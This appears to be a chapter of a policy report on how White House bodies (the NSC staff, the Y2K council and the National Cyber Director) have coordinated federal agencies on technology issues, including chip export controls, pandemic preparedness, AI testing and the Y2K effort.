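DNA screening has fared rather well on substance. Two administrations that agreed on little both wanted it, and the second made it stricter. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes its momentum to national security concerns in both parties and to industry support, but also warns about regulatory capture. Responsible companies have a commercial reason to want rules, because screening costs money and their competitors can otherwise skip it.

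OSTP's authority has been less durable. Both 2024 policies rested on the president's power to set conditions for federal research funding, so Trump could replace them without Congress, and a later president could replace his the same way. The DNA rules also do not cover private laboratories that take no federal money. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, offer ways to extend screening beyond federal grantees. NTI wants Congress to combine them early in 2027 into one law covering every supplier, with binding rules from the Commerce Department and testing by NIST.

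## The National Security Council staff

OSTP needed the National Security Council (NSC) staff to help win the Pentagon's agreement on GPS in 1996, although the NSC has little more legal power over agencies than OSTP does. Congress created the council in the National Security Act of 1947, after Franklin Roosevelt had run World War II largely through the military chiefs and a few personal advisers. Under the current law, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the council advises the president on combining domestic, foreign and military policy. Congress added its only explicit coordinating duty in 2018. That duty concerns foreign influence campaigns, and the council must carry it out "without assuming operational authority".

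The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) explains that "the NSC" can mean the council of senior officials, the staff who support it, or the process agencies use to settle disagreements. The staff have most of the influence over technology policy because they run the process.

### The ladder of committees

Brent Scowcroft, George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, built the present system of committees in 1989, and later presidents kept its outline. Trump's version is in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum he signed on his first day back in office. It has four levels:

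1. Policy coordination committees do the daily work and draft options. NSC staff chair them, and agencies usually send assistant secretaries.
2. The Deputies Committee brings together the second-ranking officials of departments. The principal deputy national security adviser chairs it.
3. The Principals Committee consists mainly of cabinet secretaries, with the national security adviser in the chair. It can settle a matter without the president only if every voting member present agrees or formally abstains.
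4. The full council, which the president chairs, takes up whatever the principals could not agree on.

The national security adviser decides what the principals discuss, which papers they read and who attends, but cannot give the defence secretary orders. Members may propose agenda items, but the adviser may leave them out. The NSC's executive secretary records the committee's decisions, and anyone who disputes the minutes has three business days to object in writing. NSC staff can add options that no agency proposed. In his memorandum, Trump tells them to present everyone's views fairly, but an agency that thinks they have failed has few places to complain.

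Control over attendance is especially important for technology policy. The memorandum's list of council members leaves out the secretary of commerce, whose department runs export controls and tests AI models. It also leaves out the health secretary and the director of OSTP. All three attend when the adviser invites them.

Most junior NSC staff are career officials on loan from agencies, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. OSTP also borrows staff from agencies, but NSC staff deal with wars and summits that the president has to attend to, so agencies have more reason to respond to their requests.

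### Reagan's interagency group on space

Reagan gave the NSC the lead on space in July 1982, after OSTP had handled it for 18 months. The national security adviser chaired the Senior Interagency Group for Space, or SIG(Space). Deputy or under secretaries represented the State, Defense and Commerce Departments, and the heads of central intelligence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the arms control agency and NASA also had seats. OSTP and OMB had no vote, as Vedda notes. One Air Force officer on the NSC staff usually supported the whole group, according to The Space Review. Colonel Gil Rye held that role in the group's early years.

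NASA wanted a permanently crewed space station, and the group asked for a study. The national security adviser would normally have signed the instructions, but the White House had Reagan sign them himself in April 1983 to show that the study mattered. The study's design strongly favoured NASA. The directive, published by NASA as *National Security Decision Directive 5-83* (1983), put the agency in charge of the working group. NASA also supplied the four scenarios for the group to compare, which ranged from the shuttle with ordinary satellites to a fully functional station.

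The other agencies still would not endorse the station. A file in the Reagan Library's *Space Station (12/01/1983-12/31/1983)* (2025) contains the report that SIG(Space) produced that August, with three options for the president:

- Commit immediately to a permanently crewed station.
- Expand the shuttle's capabilities and develop uncrewed platforms.
- Put off both until NASA had better estimates of needs, costs and risks.

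At the meeting on August 10, most members wanted Reagan either to start building (the first option) or to wait (the third). The commerce secretary wanted a fourth option that combined the first two. NASA's historical note on the directive says the agencies never completed the study. The library's papers suggest they completed a report but could not agree on a recommendation.

NASA got its decision through another body, the Cabinet Council on Commerce and Trade. Craig Fuller, who managed cabinet business for Reagan, put the station before the council on December 1, 1983, and Reagan chaired the meeting. Rye summarised the group's options, NASA gave a presentation, and a general discussion followed. There NASA could present the station as a matter of American leadership and business, and military objections presumably carried less weight than they had in SIG(Space). Reagan announced the station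 in his State of the Union address on January 25, 1984. Aviation Week (1984) put its cost at $8 billion and reported that the decision "overrode strong opposition". Michaud, a historian of the movement for space exploration, concluded that NASA had been the station's main lobby and credited the persistence of its administrator, James Beggs.

SIG(Space) did not steer any agency in this case. Its staff officer may have helped by taking the options to the second forum, but the group had no position for him to present. The episode also shows a weakness in the NSC's control of the process, because an agency head who can reach the president by another route does not have to accept a deadlock.

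Although some regarded the group as a failure, a commission on military space under Donald Rumsfeld recommended in January 2001 going back to it instead of reviving the space council. According to the Congressional Research Service, the commission's report did not explain why, but some members reportedly thought the space council had been too bureaucratic.

### The October 2022 chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most capable AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had signaled this approach in a speech three weeks earlier, saying that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies.

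Sullivan and a small technology team on the NSC staff, led by Tarun Chhabra, drove the policy. It departed from earlier practice mainly by covering China as a whole instead of a list of companies with military ties, and by not waiting for the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment, to agree to similar restrictions. Most of the deliberations remain private, so the exact division of credit between the NSC staff and Commerce officials is uncertain.

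Sullivan could not have stopped a single shipment himself. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 puts the licensing system for such goods in the Commerce Department, and its Bureau of Industry and Security had to turn the aim into rules that a customs officer could apply. That meant deciding what counted as an advanced chip. The bureau chose two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence under the new rule if it met both:

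- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gave it a score of 4,992, just over the threshold.

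The bureau also had to define which chip factories counted as advanced, extend the rules to some chips foreign firms made with American technology, and restrict the help Americans could give Chinese factories. It then had to review licence applications with the Defense, State and Energy Departments and catch smugglers, on an annual budget of roughly $190 million.

Nvidia soon designed a version of the A100 for China, the A800, with the same processing power but a connection speed of only 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 was legal to export because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds. Commerce closed this gap in October 2023, a year after the original rule. By then the Dutch and Japanese governments had introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment, after negotiations that Sullivan took part in.

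These controls pass all three tests for steering. People on the NSC staff shaped the decision, Commerce began refusing sales that it had previously allowed, and the change became part of binding rules. The case also shows the advantage of secrecy, because Commerce could issue the rules without first asking for public comment, which gave Chinese buyers less time to stockpile.

The policy only partly survived the change of president. In April 2025 Commerce tightened controls on China by requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2023 rules. In May it announced that it would rescind Biden's last extension of the policy, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In July Nvidia said the government would grant the H20 licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said that Nvidia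 could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. Commerce changed its licensing policy in January 2026 to allow these sales. The H200's processing score is more than three times the 2022 threshold.

The restrictions on chip-making equipment held up better over that period. But the government had abandoned the aim behind the chip rules, the largest possible lead, and was earning money from sales it had once forbidden. Trump had also dismissed the NSC's senior director for technology in April 2025. A full technology staff might have argued against the H200 decision but could hardly have prevented it, because the president can use the licensing system to carry out whichever policy he prefers.

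### Preparing for pandemics

The NSC staff's handling of pandemics has depended heavily on how recent the last one was. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Obama's NSC set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence. Trump kept it for more than a year. In May 2018 his new national security adviser, John Bolton, merged it into a larger directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. The head of the original directorate, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the same month.

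Covid-19 made the merger a public controversy. Beth Cameron, who had run the original directorate under Obama, argued in March 2020 that closing it had slowed the government's response. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged one, replied that the biodefence experts had stayed and that combining related subjects had made the team stronger. Morrison's argument has some merit, since the NSC still had people who understood epidemics after Bolton's reorganisation. Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, pressed for limits on travel from China in January 2020. One of the worst early failures, a faulty test for the virus, happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But after 2018 no senior NSC official worked solely on epidemics, and one who did might have noticed the testing problem sooner.

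Biden restored the directorate in his first days in office. Congress then tried to make the arrangement permanent. In December 2022 it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy within the Executive Office of the President and made its director a member of the NSC by law. This gave the director the same formal membership as the secretaries of state and defence, which the health secretary does not have. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and physician, became the first director in the summer of 2023. The office helped coordinate the response to bird flu in dairy cattle.

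Trump's January 2025 memorandum lists the director among the council's members. But within weeks of his inauguration, press reports described an office with one remaining employee, down from about 20 under Biden. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, took charge of the subject as a member of the NSC staff, not as the office's director, and resigned that July. Trump had still not appointed a director by then. The office was therefore dormant or nearly so in the summer of 2025, less than three years after Congress created it. Parker's departure may also have contributed to OSTP's long delay in replacing the rules on dangerous pathogens, because the national security adviser was supposed to help write the new ones.

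The director's legal seat on the council had protected the office no better than the 1988 law protected the space council.

### The 2024 memorandum on AI

Biden's 2023 order on AI had asked the NSC staff to help prepare a separate document for military and intelligence uses, which the order mostly left aside. Biden signed it as a national security memorandum on October 24, 2024. It told agencies to adopt AI faster, protect the companies developing it from spies, and test the most capable models for dangers. These were the main testing tasks:

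| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Develop quick classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks | 120 days |
| Energy Department | Develop quick tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days |
| AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release, with the developers' consent | 180 days |
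| AI Safety Institute | Publish guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | 180 days |
| Energy and Homeland Security Departments, with the institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 210 days |
| AI Safety Institute | Report its findings to the president through the national security adviser | 270 days, then yearly |

A companion framework barred national security agencies from certain uses of AI, such as removing human control from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

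The division of labour was sensible, because the National Security Agency and the Energy Department have information about cyberweapons and nuclear weapons that they cannot share with a civilian institute. But the timing was bad, because Biden had 88 days left in office, so every deadline in the table fell under his successor.

The institute's tests of two models, which the memorandum called for, are weak evidence of the memorandum's influence. The institute published tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model in December, but it had signed agreements with both companies in August, before Biden signed the memorandum. The classified tests would be better evidence, since the agencies responsible for them had less reason to build them without being told to, but outsiders have no good way to check what those agencies did.

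Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day and soon afterwards told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it. Neither step revoked the memorandum by name. The White House announced no decision on the memorandum in 2025, and its standing has been uncertain since the review began. Commerce renamed the institute in June 2025 and dropped "safety" from the title, but kept it as the companies' main point of contact for testing, the role Biden's memorandum had assigned to it. Commerce may well have kept that role for its own reasons.

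### The staff cuts of 2025

Most of the people who would have followed up on the memorandum were gone by then. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) describes the removals from the viewpoint of an intelligence official dismissed in one of them. On January 22, 2025, officials told 160 career staff on loan from agencies to clear their desks. On April 2, Trump dismissed several more people, including three senior directors he had appointed himself, after a far-right activist brought him a list of supposed enemies. On May 1, he removed the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and made Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, acting adviser as well. Three weeks later, the White House put more than 100 staff on leave.

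These are approximate numbers of policy staff, excluding most support workers:

| Time | Policy staff |
|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | 50 |
| Clinton | 100 |
| George W. Bush | 204 |
| Obama, at the peak | 222 |
| Trump, end of first term | 110 to 119 |
| Biden, end of term | 186 |
| Trump, June 2025 | Fewer than 50 |

Other totals are much larger. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that officials planned to cut a staff of 350 by about half. A source told NPR, for *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup*, that the NSC would end up about as large as it was when Trump first left office. Kelly Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who helped run the NSC's paperwork under Obama, points out that some administrations count record keepers and White House Situation Room staff and others do not. But NOTUS's *Trump Is Operating With a Diminished National Security Council*, citing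 multiple sources, also reported fewer than 50 policy experts.

The White House began rehiring within months, starting with Asia staff (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025, *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size*). In the late spring of 2026, Rubio's allies took over several senior posts, and a Reuters report carried by Geo News suggested that the NSC might regain some influence (*White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, 2026). By August, a deputy adviser close to Vice President Vance was leaving (Slattery, 2026, *White House national security official to depart administration*). In September, Trump made Rubio's position permanent (Curtis, 2026, *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*).

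### Was the old process worth keeping?

Officials who defended the cuts said that the levels of committees wasted time. One told Axios that agencies fight each other under some presidents and may then need such a process, but that Trump's cabinet members liked each other and knew their job was to carry out his wishes. The administration's example was Syria, where four cabinet members simply told their departments to end sanctions after Trump announced in May 2025 that he wanted to do so. Alexander Gray, the NSC's chief of staff in Trump's first term, told NOTUS that coordination "doesn't require this huge staff".

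Senior officials from administrations of both parties had also objected to the NSC staff's size or reach. Two of Obama's defence secretaries, Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, had complained that NSC staff were micromanaging the Pentagon and contacting military commanders directly. Trump's former adviser Robert O'Brien wanted a policy staff of 60, which he said was the number Eisenhower had, according to Bowman and Ordoñez (2025). The NSC's worst scandal, the secret sale of arms to Iran under Reagan, came from staff running operations themselves.

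The Syria example works because the president had already decided and each department knew what to do. It is less helpful when nobody has noticed that two agencies are about to come into conflict. Adams-Smith gives a case from early 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration closed the airspace over El Paso because the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had deployed new anti-drone equipment without coordinating with it. Cabinet secretaries who get along well can still be unaware of a problem like that, which meetings of assistant secretaries exist to catch.

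Critics' main evidence against the cuts is the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Defense One's *The National Security Council is missing in action* (2026) blamed the weakened NSC for the lack of a consistent rationale, and *The “Anti-Strategic President” Needs to Revive a Policy Process to Resolve Iran* (Campbell, 2026) called the interagency process dormant. Curlee argues that a working NSC would have prepared for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the evacuation of Americans from the region.

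The argument about the strait is weaker than it looks, because Curlee also reports that the Joint Chiefs had warned Trump that Iran might close it, and he went ahead anyway. George W. Bush had a staff of more than 200 and still failed to plan for Iraq after the 2003 invasion, because his vice president and defence secretary bypassed the process. The evacuation is a better example. The State Department did not urge Americans to leave until two days after the strikes began, when airspace was already closed. Someone whose job was to ask about evacuation could have got charter flights arranged in advance without having to change the president's mind.

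Even a fully staffed NSC tends to neglect slow problems, because the same few senior people handle wars, hostages and state visits, and they put off subjects that aren't in crisis. The pandemic directorate is the obvious example. The best defense of the NSC is that any office close to the president will have this problem, and that an office far from the president would have plenty of time but be ignored. That is probably right, but it is a reason to make an office outside the NSC responsible for slow problems as well.

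Security agencies also have an advantage throughout the system, as the old complaints about SIG(Space)'s military focus and Trump's list of council members both suggest. This bias was arguably useful for the chip controls, because the Commerce Department also promotes exports and might not have proposed such broad restrictions. It would be less useful for questions such as how to test consumer AI products. When Congress created a National Cyber Director outside the NSC in 2021, the NSC staff kept their own cyber official, and the two became rivals.

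Congress learns little about any of this. The Senate does not confirm the national security adviser, and neither the adviser nor the staff routinely testify about policy. Supporters answer that a president is entitled to confidential advice. As secretary of state, Rubio must appear before committees, which can use the chance to question him about the council's work. But Adams-Smith argues that an adviser who also runs a department cannot be an honest broker between that department and the others.

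In 2016 Congress limited the professional staff to 200 people in response to the complaints of micromanagement. A House proposal, described in a congressional briefing that FAS hosts, would have set the limit at 100. Congress set no minimum, so Trump's cuts complied with the cap. Several Republican legislators were unconcerned about the cuts in 2025. Senator Josh Hawley told NOTUS that he did not know how many people the NSC should have, and that he could call around and ask, "but I just don't".

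## The Year 2000 computer council, 1998 to 2000

The NSC staff tend to put off slow problems. The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a slow problem with a fixed deadline, and President Clinton gave it to a temporary council that worked on nothing else.

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so 1966 became 66. Banks and government agencies kept the practice in the systems they built later. On January 1, 2000, many of these programs would read "00" as 1900. A payroll or pension system that subtracted one date from another could produce wrong results or stop.

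Agencies had to find the dates in their computer systems before they could correct them. The Social Security Administration alone had more than 50 million lines of code to check, according to Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020). Engineers also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and power plants, because nobody knew how many depended on the date.

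An agency could repair its own computers and still fail because of someone else's. Government Executive reported that Social Security had 92 per cent of its critical systems ready in June 1998, but the Treasury office that sent out its payments was behind. States ran food stamps and Medicaid with federal money. Private companies ran most of the electricity and telephone networks, and no single agency could fix their software.

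### John Koskinen's job

Federal agencies had been meeting about the Year 2000 problem since late 1995, and in 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged Clinton to put one presidential aide in charge. Clinton did so on February 4, 1998, by signing the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), an executive order that set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. The council's chair, an Assistant to the President, would report to Clinton at least quarterly, jointly with the director of OMB.

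Clinton chose John Koskinen, who had been OMB's deputy director for management until the previous July. Koskinen later suggested that he might have been the only person willing to take the job, but he had also coordinated agencies through the government shutdowns of 1995 and knew most of their senior managers.

The order required each department to send a representative with enough authority to commit its resources. Koskinen visited the agency heads and told them he needed people who could make decisions on the spot. He also invited independent regulators, which usually stay out of White House initiatives. All of them agreed to join, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

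Koskinen had a small staff and relied on the agencies for more people. Agency heads had to give him information and personnel when he asked, but the order did not let him move their money or overrule them.

At an early meeting, the council's members spent an afternoon listing the parts of the economy where computer failures would do serious harm. They expected to name power, telephones, finance and transport, but ended up with 25 areas. Koskinen set up a working group for each, usually led by a federal agency and a national trade association. Some associations objected that their work was writing policy papers and lobbying, and that they had never organised operations. The groups eventually worked with more than 250 organisations, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

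### Grades and percentages

OMB had been publishing quarterly reports on agencies' progress since 1997. It sorted the 24 largest agencies into three tiers, at first placing four in the bottom tier, 12 in the middle and eight in the top. From 1998, agencies in the lower two tiers had to report every month. OMB also moved the deadline for putting repaired systems into use from November 1999 to March 1999, which left time to deal with systems that were late.

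Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, graded each agency in his own quarterly report cards. The grades reflected how many critical systems an agency had fixed, how many it would probably fix by March 1999, and other factors such as its contingency plans. In June 1998, four months after Clinton created the council, Horn gave the government as a whole an F.

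OMB counted 21 per cent of critical systems as ready in May 1997. These are the later figures, with Horn's overall grades:

| Date | Critical systems ready | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | 50% | D |
| February 1999 | 79% | C+ |
| June 1999 | 93% | B- |
| September 1999 | 95% | B- |
| November 1999 | 99% | B+ |

The last edition of OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) before the date change reported that only eight of 6,175 critical systems remained unfinished in mid-December.

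The agencies' progress figures were less reliable than they look. Agencies decided which of their systems were critical and reported their own progress, and GAO warned that without independent reviews OMB could not be sure the reports were accurate, according to Route Fifty. After the Pentagon added 33 systems to its list in 1999, Horn called its figures "about as consistent as the stock market" (Government Executive's *Horn* (1999)). The administration objected that Horn was grading forecasts. Outside checks did help, and the Pentagon's auditors alone wrote more than 200 reports on its Y2K work.

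Services could also fail even after agencies had repaired their own computers. In 1999 OMB picked 43 programmes that directly affected people's health, safety or welfare, such as Medicare and air traffic control, and gave each a lead agency that had to test it from end to end. In December, 99.9 per cent of critical systems were ready, but only 30 of the 43 programmes were. Ten of the other 13 depended on states, a few of which had not finished.

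### Who made the agencies move?

The Energy Department said measures such as Horn's report cards got senior managers' attention. Agencies also faced more than 100 congressional hearings over four years. Koskinen used embarrassment more gently. He invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting, expecting governors who had none to appoint one quickly.

The Defense Department is probably the best example of an agency that changed course. In June 1998, Horn expected it to have only 46 per cent of its critical systems ready by the March deadline. That August, the defence secretary ordered the department's leaders to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness, an order the department later called the turning point. Koskinen attended the secretary's monthly Y2K meetings. His presence presumably helped, but Congress, OMB and the department's own auditors were also applying pressure.

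The council deserves less credit for preparing federal computers than its name suggests. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (June 1999) explained that OMB closely oversaw federal programmes while the council coordinated work with states, companies and other countries. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had no central Y2K programme in January 1998, set one up in response to GAO's recommendations. The council's own work is easier to see outside the federal government, where OMB had no budgets to review.

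In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds, which helped agencies across the government. Of this, $1.1 billion was for the Pentagon. OMB approved agencies' requests, and Congress then had 15 days to consider them. The Treasury Department said it could not have fixed some of its most important systems without this money.

The estimated federal cost rose from under $3 billion at the start to $5.4 billion in September 1998, $8.38 billion in December 1999, and about $8.5 billion in later estimates. These figures exclude routine replacements and the federal share of repairs to state systems. Koskinen thought the increases showed how hard the problem was, since experienced managers kept finding more work than they had expected. He was partly right, but the Pentagon raised its estimate by $1.05 billion in 1999 as it drew on the emergency fund, so some of the growth may reflect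 the money available.

### The information-sharing law

Soon after Koskinen started, finance and telephone companies told him their lawyers would not let them discuss Y2K with competitors. Sharing test results might break antitrust law, and a company that wrongly said a product was safe might get sued. The Justice Department said in July 1998 that sharing such information did not in itself raise an antitrust problem, but companies still had to worry about lawsuits.

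The administration proposed a Y2K bill, and Koskinen told Congress that if it could do only one thing about the problem, it should pass that bill. There was no time for the usual hearings and debate, so he needed a bill that nobody in either chamber would object to, although trial lawyers disliked limits on liability. Congress passed it within days in the autumn of 1998, and Clinton signed it on October 19.

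The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) changed the rules in several ways:

- In most private lawsuits, nobody could use a company's labelled Y2K disclosure as evidence to prove that what it said was true.
- Someone suing over a false Y2K statement generally had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless. The standard was slightly different for a company repeating someone else's statement.
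- Companies could cooperate on Y2K repairs without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts.
- Agencies could collect Y2K information in confidence. They could not release it under freedom of information law, and nobody could use it in a civil lawsuit.
- The council's working groups did not have to follow the usual rules for federal advisory committees, though they had to publish their members and who attended.

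The law did not excuse companies from fixing anything, and regulators kept their powers. Most of its protections covered only statements and cooperation before mid-July 2001.

The council said companies became more open afterwards. Several large telephone companies offered to share information with smaller ones, and leaders of the power industry began regional meetings about faults and tests. But the council's first public assessment of the economy, in January 1999, mostly described how its working groups were coordinating and contained few numbers on readiness, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Koskinen pressed industries to publish their progress even when it was poor. He told them the public would believe a group that admitted it was only 40 per cent done, because a liar would claim to have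 finished.

### A quiet New Year

Koskinen had called his position "the greatest bag holder job in the world". People would blame him if things went badly and ask what the fuss had been about if they went well.

The date rollovers went well, despite some failures. A Pentagon system for processing satellite intelligence failed and did not fully recover until January 3. Wind-shear detectors failed at eight sites for about two hours, and medical providers submitted at least 50,000 Medicare claims with the wrong century. None of these problems caused serious disruption, and many people concluded that the threat had been exaggerated.

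Critics who thought the United States had overspent found their best evidence abroad. Many countries had started late and spent much less than the roughly $100 billion in public and private money spent in the United States, yet they also had few problems. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) acknowledged that this was "somewhat surprising" but still judged the American effort justified.

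Koskinen gave two explanations in *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000). Most developing countries ran their power and telephone networks on analogue equipment that did not use dates. Countries that started late could also use what others had learned. American engineers, for instance, had spent about a year testing lifts before establishing that they were safe, so nobody else needed to repeat the work. The Senate committee added that many countries had set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the repair. It also noted that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many.

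The sceptics were right about embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts predicted that 2 to 3 per cent would fail, but tests at the end of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent. They were probably wrong about large financial and administrative systems, because programmers found faults there before the date arrived, and nobody could have fixed a big bank's software over a weekend in January. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 per cent of its systems would have stopped without repairs.

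Koskinen also said that no bank or power company he knew regretted the expense. That is weak evidence, because few managers would admit to wasting hundreds of millions of dollars. The foreign comparison is weak too, since it mostly shows that countries with simpler systems needed less work. A heavily computerised country that had done almost nothing would be a much better test. The effort as a whole was worthwhile, but the quiet New Year cannot show that all $100 billion was necessary or how much of the success was due to the council.

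### Closing on purpose

The council stayed open for the leap day, February 29, 2000. Most century years are not leap years, but 2000 was, and some software did not account for it. Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility went down for about ten hours that day. The council published its final report in late March and closed on March 31, according to The IT Law Wiki. Its information centre, where 175 to 200 people had monitored the New Year around the world, closed that June.

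Clinton had created the council for one problem, which was now over. Closing the council avoided a long dormancy like the space council's, but the government also lost its only senior official with time to work on computers across all the agencies. That September, GAO complained that nobody had sustained this leadership and reported that 24 of the largest agencies had significant weaknesses in computer security.

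Agencies kept much of the practical work, including newer software, contingency plans and lists of the computers they owned. Koskinen said no agency had previously had a complete list. GAO wanted Congress to create a chief information officer for the whole government. OMB opposed a separate office because its deputy director for management already had the necessary powers. The E-Government Act of 2002 put a new office inside OMB, and GAO considered its request largely met.

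### What depended on the deadline

OMB warned in 2000 that the Y2K approach might not suit other computer problems, because Y2K was finite and had a fixed deadline, while security threats kept changing. GAO replied that other problems also needed sustained, focused leadership.

OMB was right about the grades, which worked because agencies could count their systems, agree roughly on what "ready" meant and eventually reach 100 per cent. Computer security can't be 93 per cent complete in the same way, because attackers will find new weaknesses in systems that passed last year's tests. The deadline also made delay obvious and helped Congress accept special legal protections and emergency money, since both would soon end. Agencies may have tolerated Koskinen more readily because he would be gone in two years.

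Other features of the Y2K effort did not depend on having a deadline or a clear end point. Even when a problem is permanent, a chair can have access to the president and departments can send people with authority to decide. Legal protection for sharing information could also outlast a single crisis, and companies reporting AI incidents may want something similar. Congress would have to decide whether to make that protection permanent, a choice it avoided in 1998 by having the Y2K law's main protections expire.

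## The National Cyber Director, from 2021

When the Y2K council closed, no senior official was left to lead on computer security across the agencies. Barack Obama partly filled the gap in 2009 by putting a cybersecurity coordinator on the NSC staff. Segal (2018) describes the job as coordinating the government's approach and mediating disputes between agencies. According to CyberScoop, the job extended to the Pentagon's offensive and defensive operations.

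No statute established the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator, and Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, abolished it in May 2018. The coordinator, Rob Joyce, was already returning to the National Security Agency. An NSC spokesman said removing the post would reduce bureaucracy and increase accountability, according to CBS News' *White House cybersecurity coordinator position eliminated*.

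It became harder to tell who was accountable for cybersecurity. In September 2018 the White House published a national cyber strategy and told NSC staff to coordinate the plan for carrying it out. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) called clear leadership "urgently" needed, because it was unclear which official was supposed to hold agencies to the plan.

### The Solarium proposal

In August 2018 Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, named after a strategy exercise that Eisenhower ran in 1953. The 14 commissioners included members of Congress, outside experts, and officials from the Pentagon, the FBI and other agencies. In March 2020 they made 82 recommendations, including the creation of a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director, with a staff, in the Executive Office of the President.

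Expert commissions had also asked for stronger White House leadership on cybersecurity in 2008 and 2016. It helped that this commission included legislators. *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act* (Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding, 2020), written by two of those legislators and a third commissioner, argued for a bill creating the post. Senator Ben Sasse, another commissioner, said that "nobody would design the structure we have now from scratch", according to MeriTalk. Fellow commissioner Frank Cilluffo compared the director to a head coach who would make the offensive and defensive coordinators work from one plan.

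The commissioners disagreed about whether the Senate should confirm the director. A national security adviser could not abolish a confirmed official's post in a reorganisation, and congressional committees could call that official to testify. But a president might confide less in someone who answers to Congress, and the post would be vacant during every search and confirmation fight.

Congress created the office in the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on January 1, 2021. Trump had vetoed the act for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him.

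### What the law granted

The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy. The other main duties are to:

- lead the coordination of the national cyber strategy's implementation, and assess whether it is working
- review agencies' annual budget proposals and advise their heads whether these fit the strategy
- prepare joint plans for responding to major cyberattacks
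- work with OMB, the attorney general and others to streamline cybersecurity rules
- report to Congress every year on threats, and on agencies' progress with the strategy

Most of these duties came with no power to make anyone comply. Agency heads kept all their legal authority, and the director may not interfere with criminal investigations, military operations, diplomacy or intelligence work. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* concludes that the director has no independent authority beyond hiring staff. It adds that the director can recommend budget changes but cannot force an agency to make them.

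The staffing terms were more generous, and few White House offices start with permission to be as large. The director can hire up to 75 people outside the usual civil service and pay rules, and ordinary civil servants do not count toward that cap. Agencies can also lend staff for up to three years without charge.

### Inglis, Neuberger and the missing money

Joe Biden took office less than three weeks after the law passed. Before filling the director's post, he filled a competing one, making Anne Neuberger of the National Security Agency his deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. By the time the first director, Chris Inglis, started work in July 2021, Neuberger had handled the ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline and had helped write an order on federal computer security, which Biden had signed.

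Inglis was a former deputy director of the National Security Agency and had served on the Solarium Commission. Congress had created his office without funding it, so he had almost no money and spent his first four months with very few staff. The infrastructure act provided $21 million that November, more than two and a half times what OSTP gets in a year.

Inglis used some of that time to write a statement of intent, published in October 2021. GAO identified seven lines of work in the statement, including protecting state, local and private networks, making the government's own networks a model for others, and reviewing budgets with OMB. Inglis also gained a direct link to OMB when its chief information security officer, Chris DeRusha, became a deputy national cyber director while keeping his OMB job. DeRusha could then write a security policy in one office and enforce it from the other.

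Inglis and Neuberger divided the work roughly into domestic and foreign. Inglis concentrated on making American networks harder to attack and on getting agencies and companies to plan together. Neuberger handled foreign governments, sanctions, and military and intelligence operations. The division was never strict, because Neuberger also led the push for minimum security rules for domestic pipelines and water systems. The statute did little to clarify it, since it requires the director to offer the NSC staff advice "for their consideration".

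Neuberger had the stronger position in a crisis because she could take disputes to the NSC's committees, where officials were used to settling them. Inglis had to persuade people to attend meetings of his own. But he had more time, so slow work such as writing a national strategy suited his office better, and the strategy became its main product.

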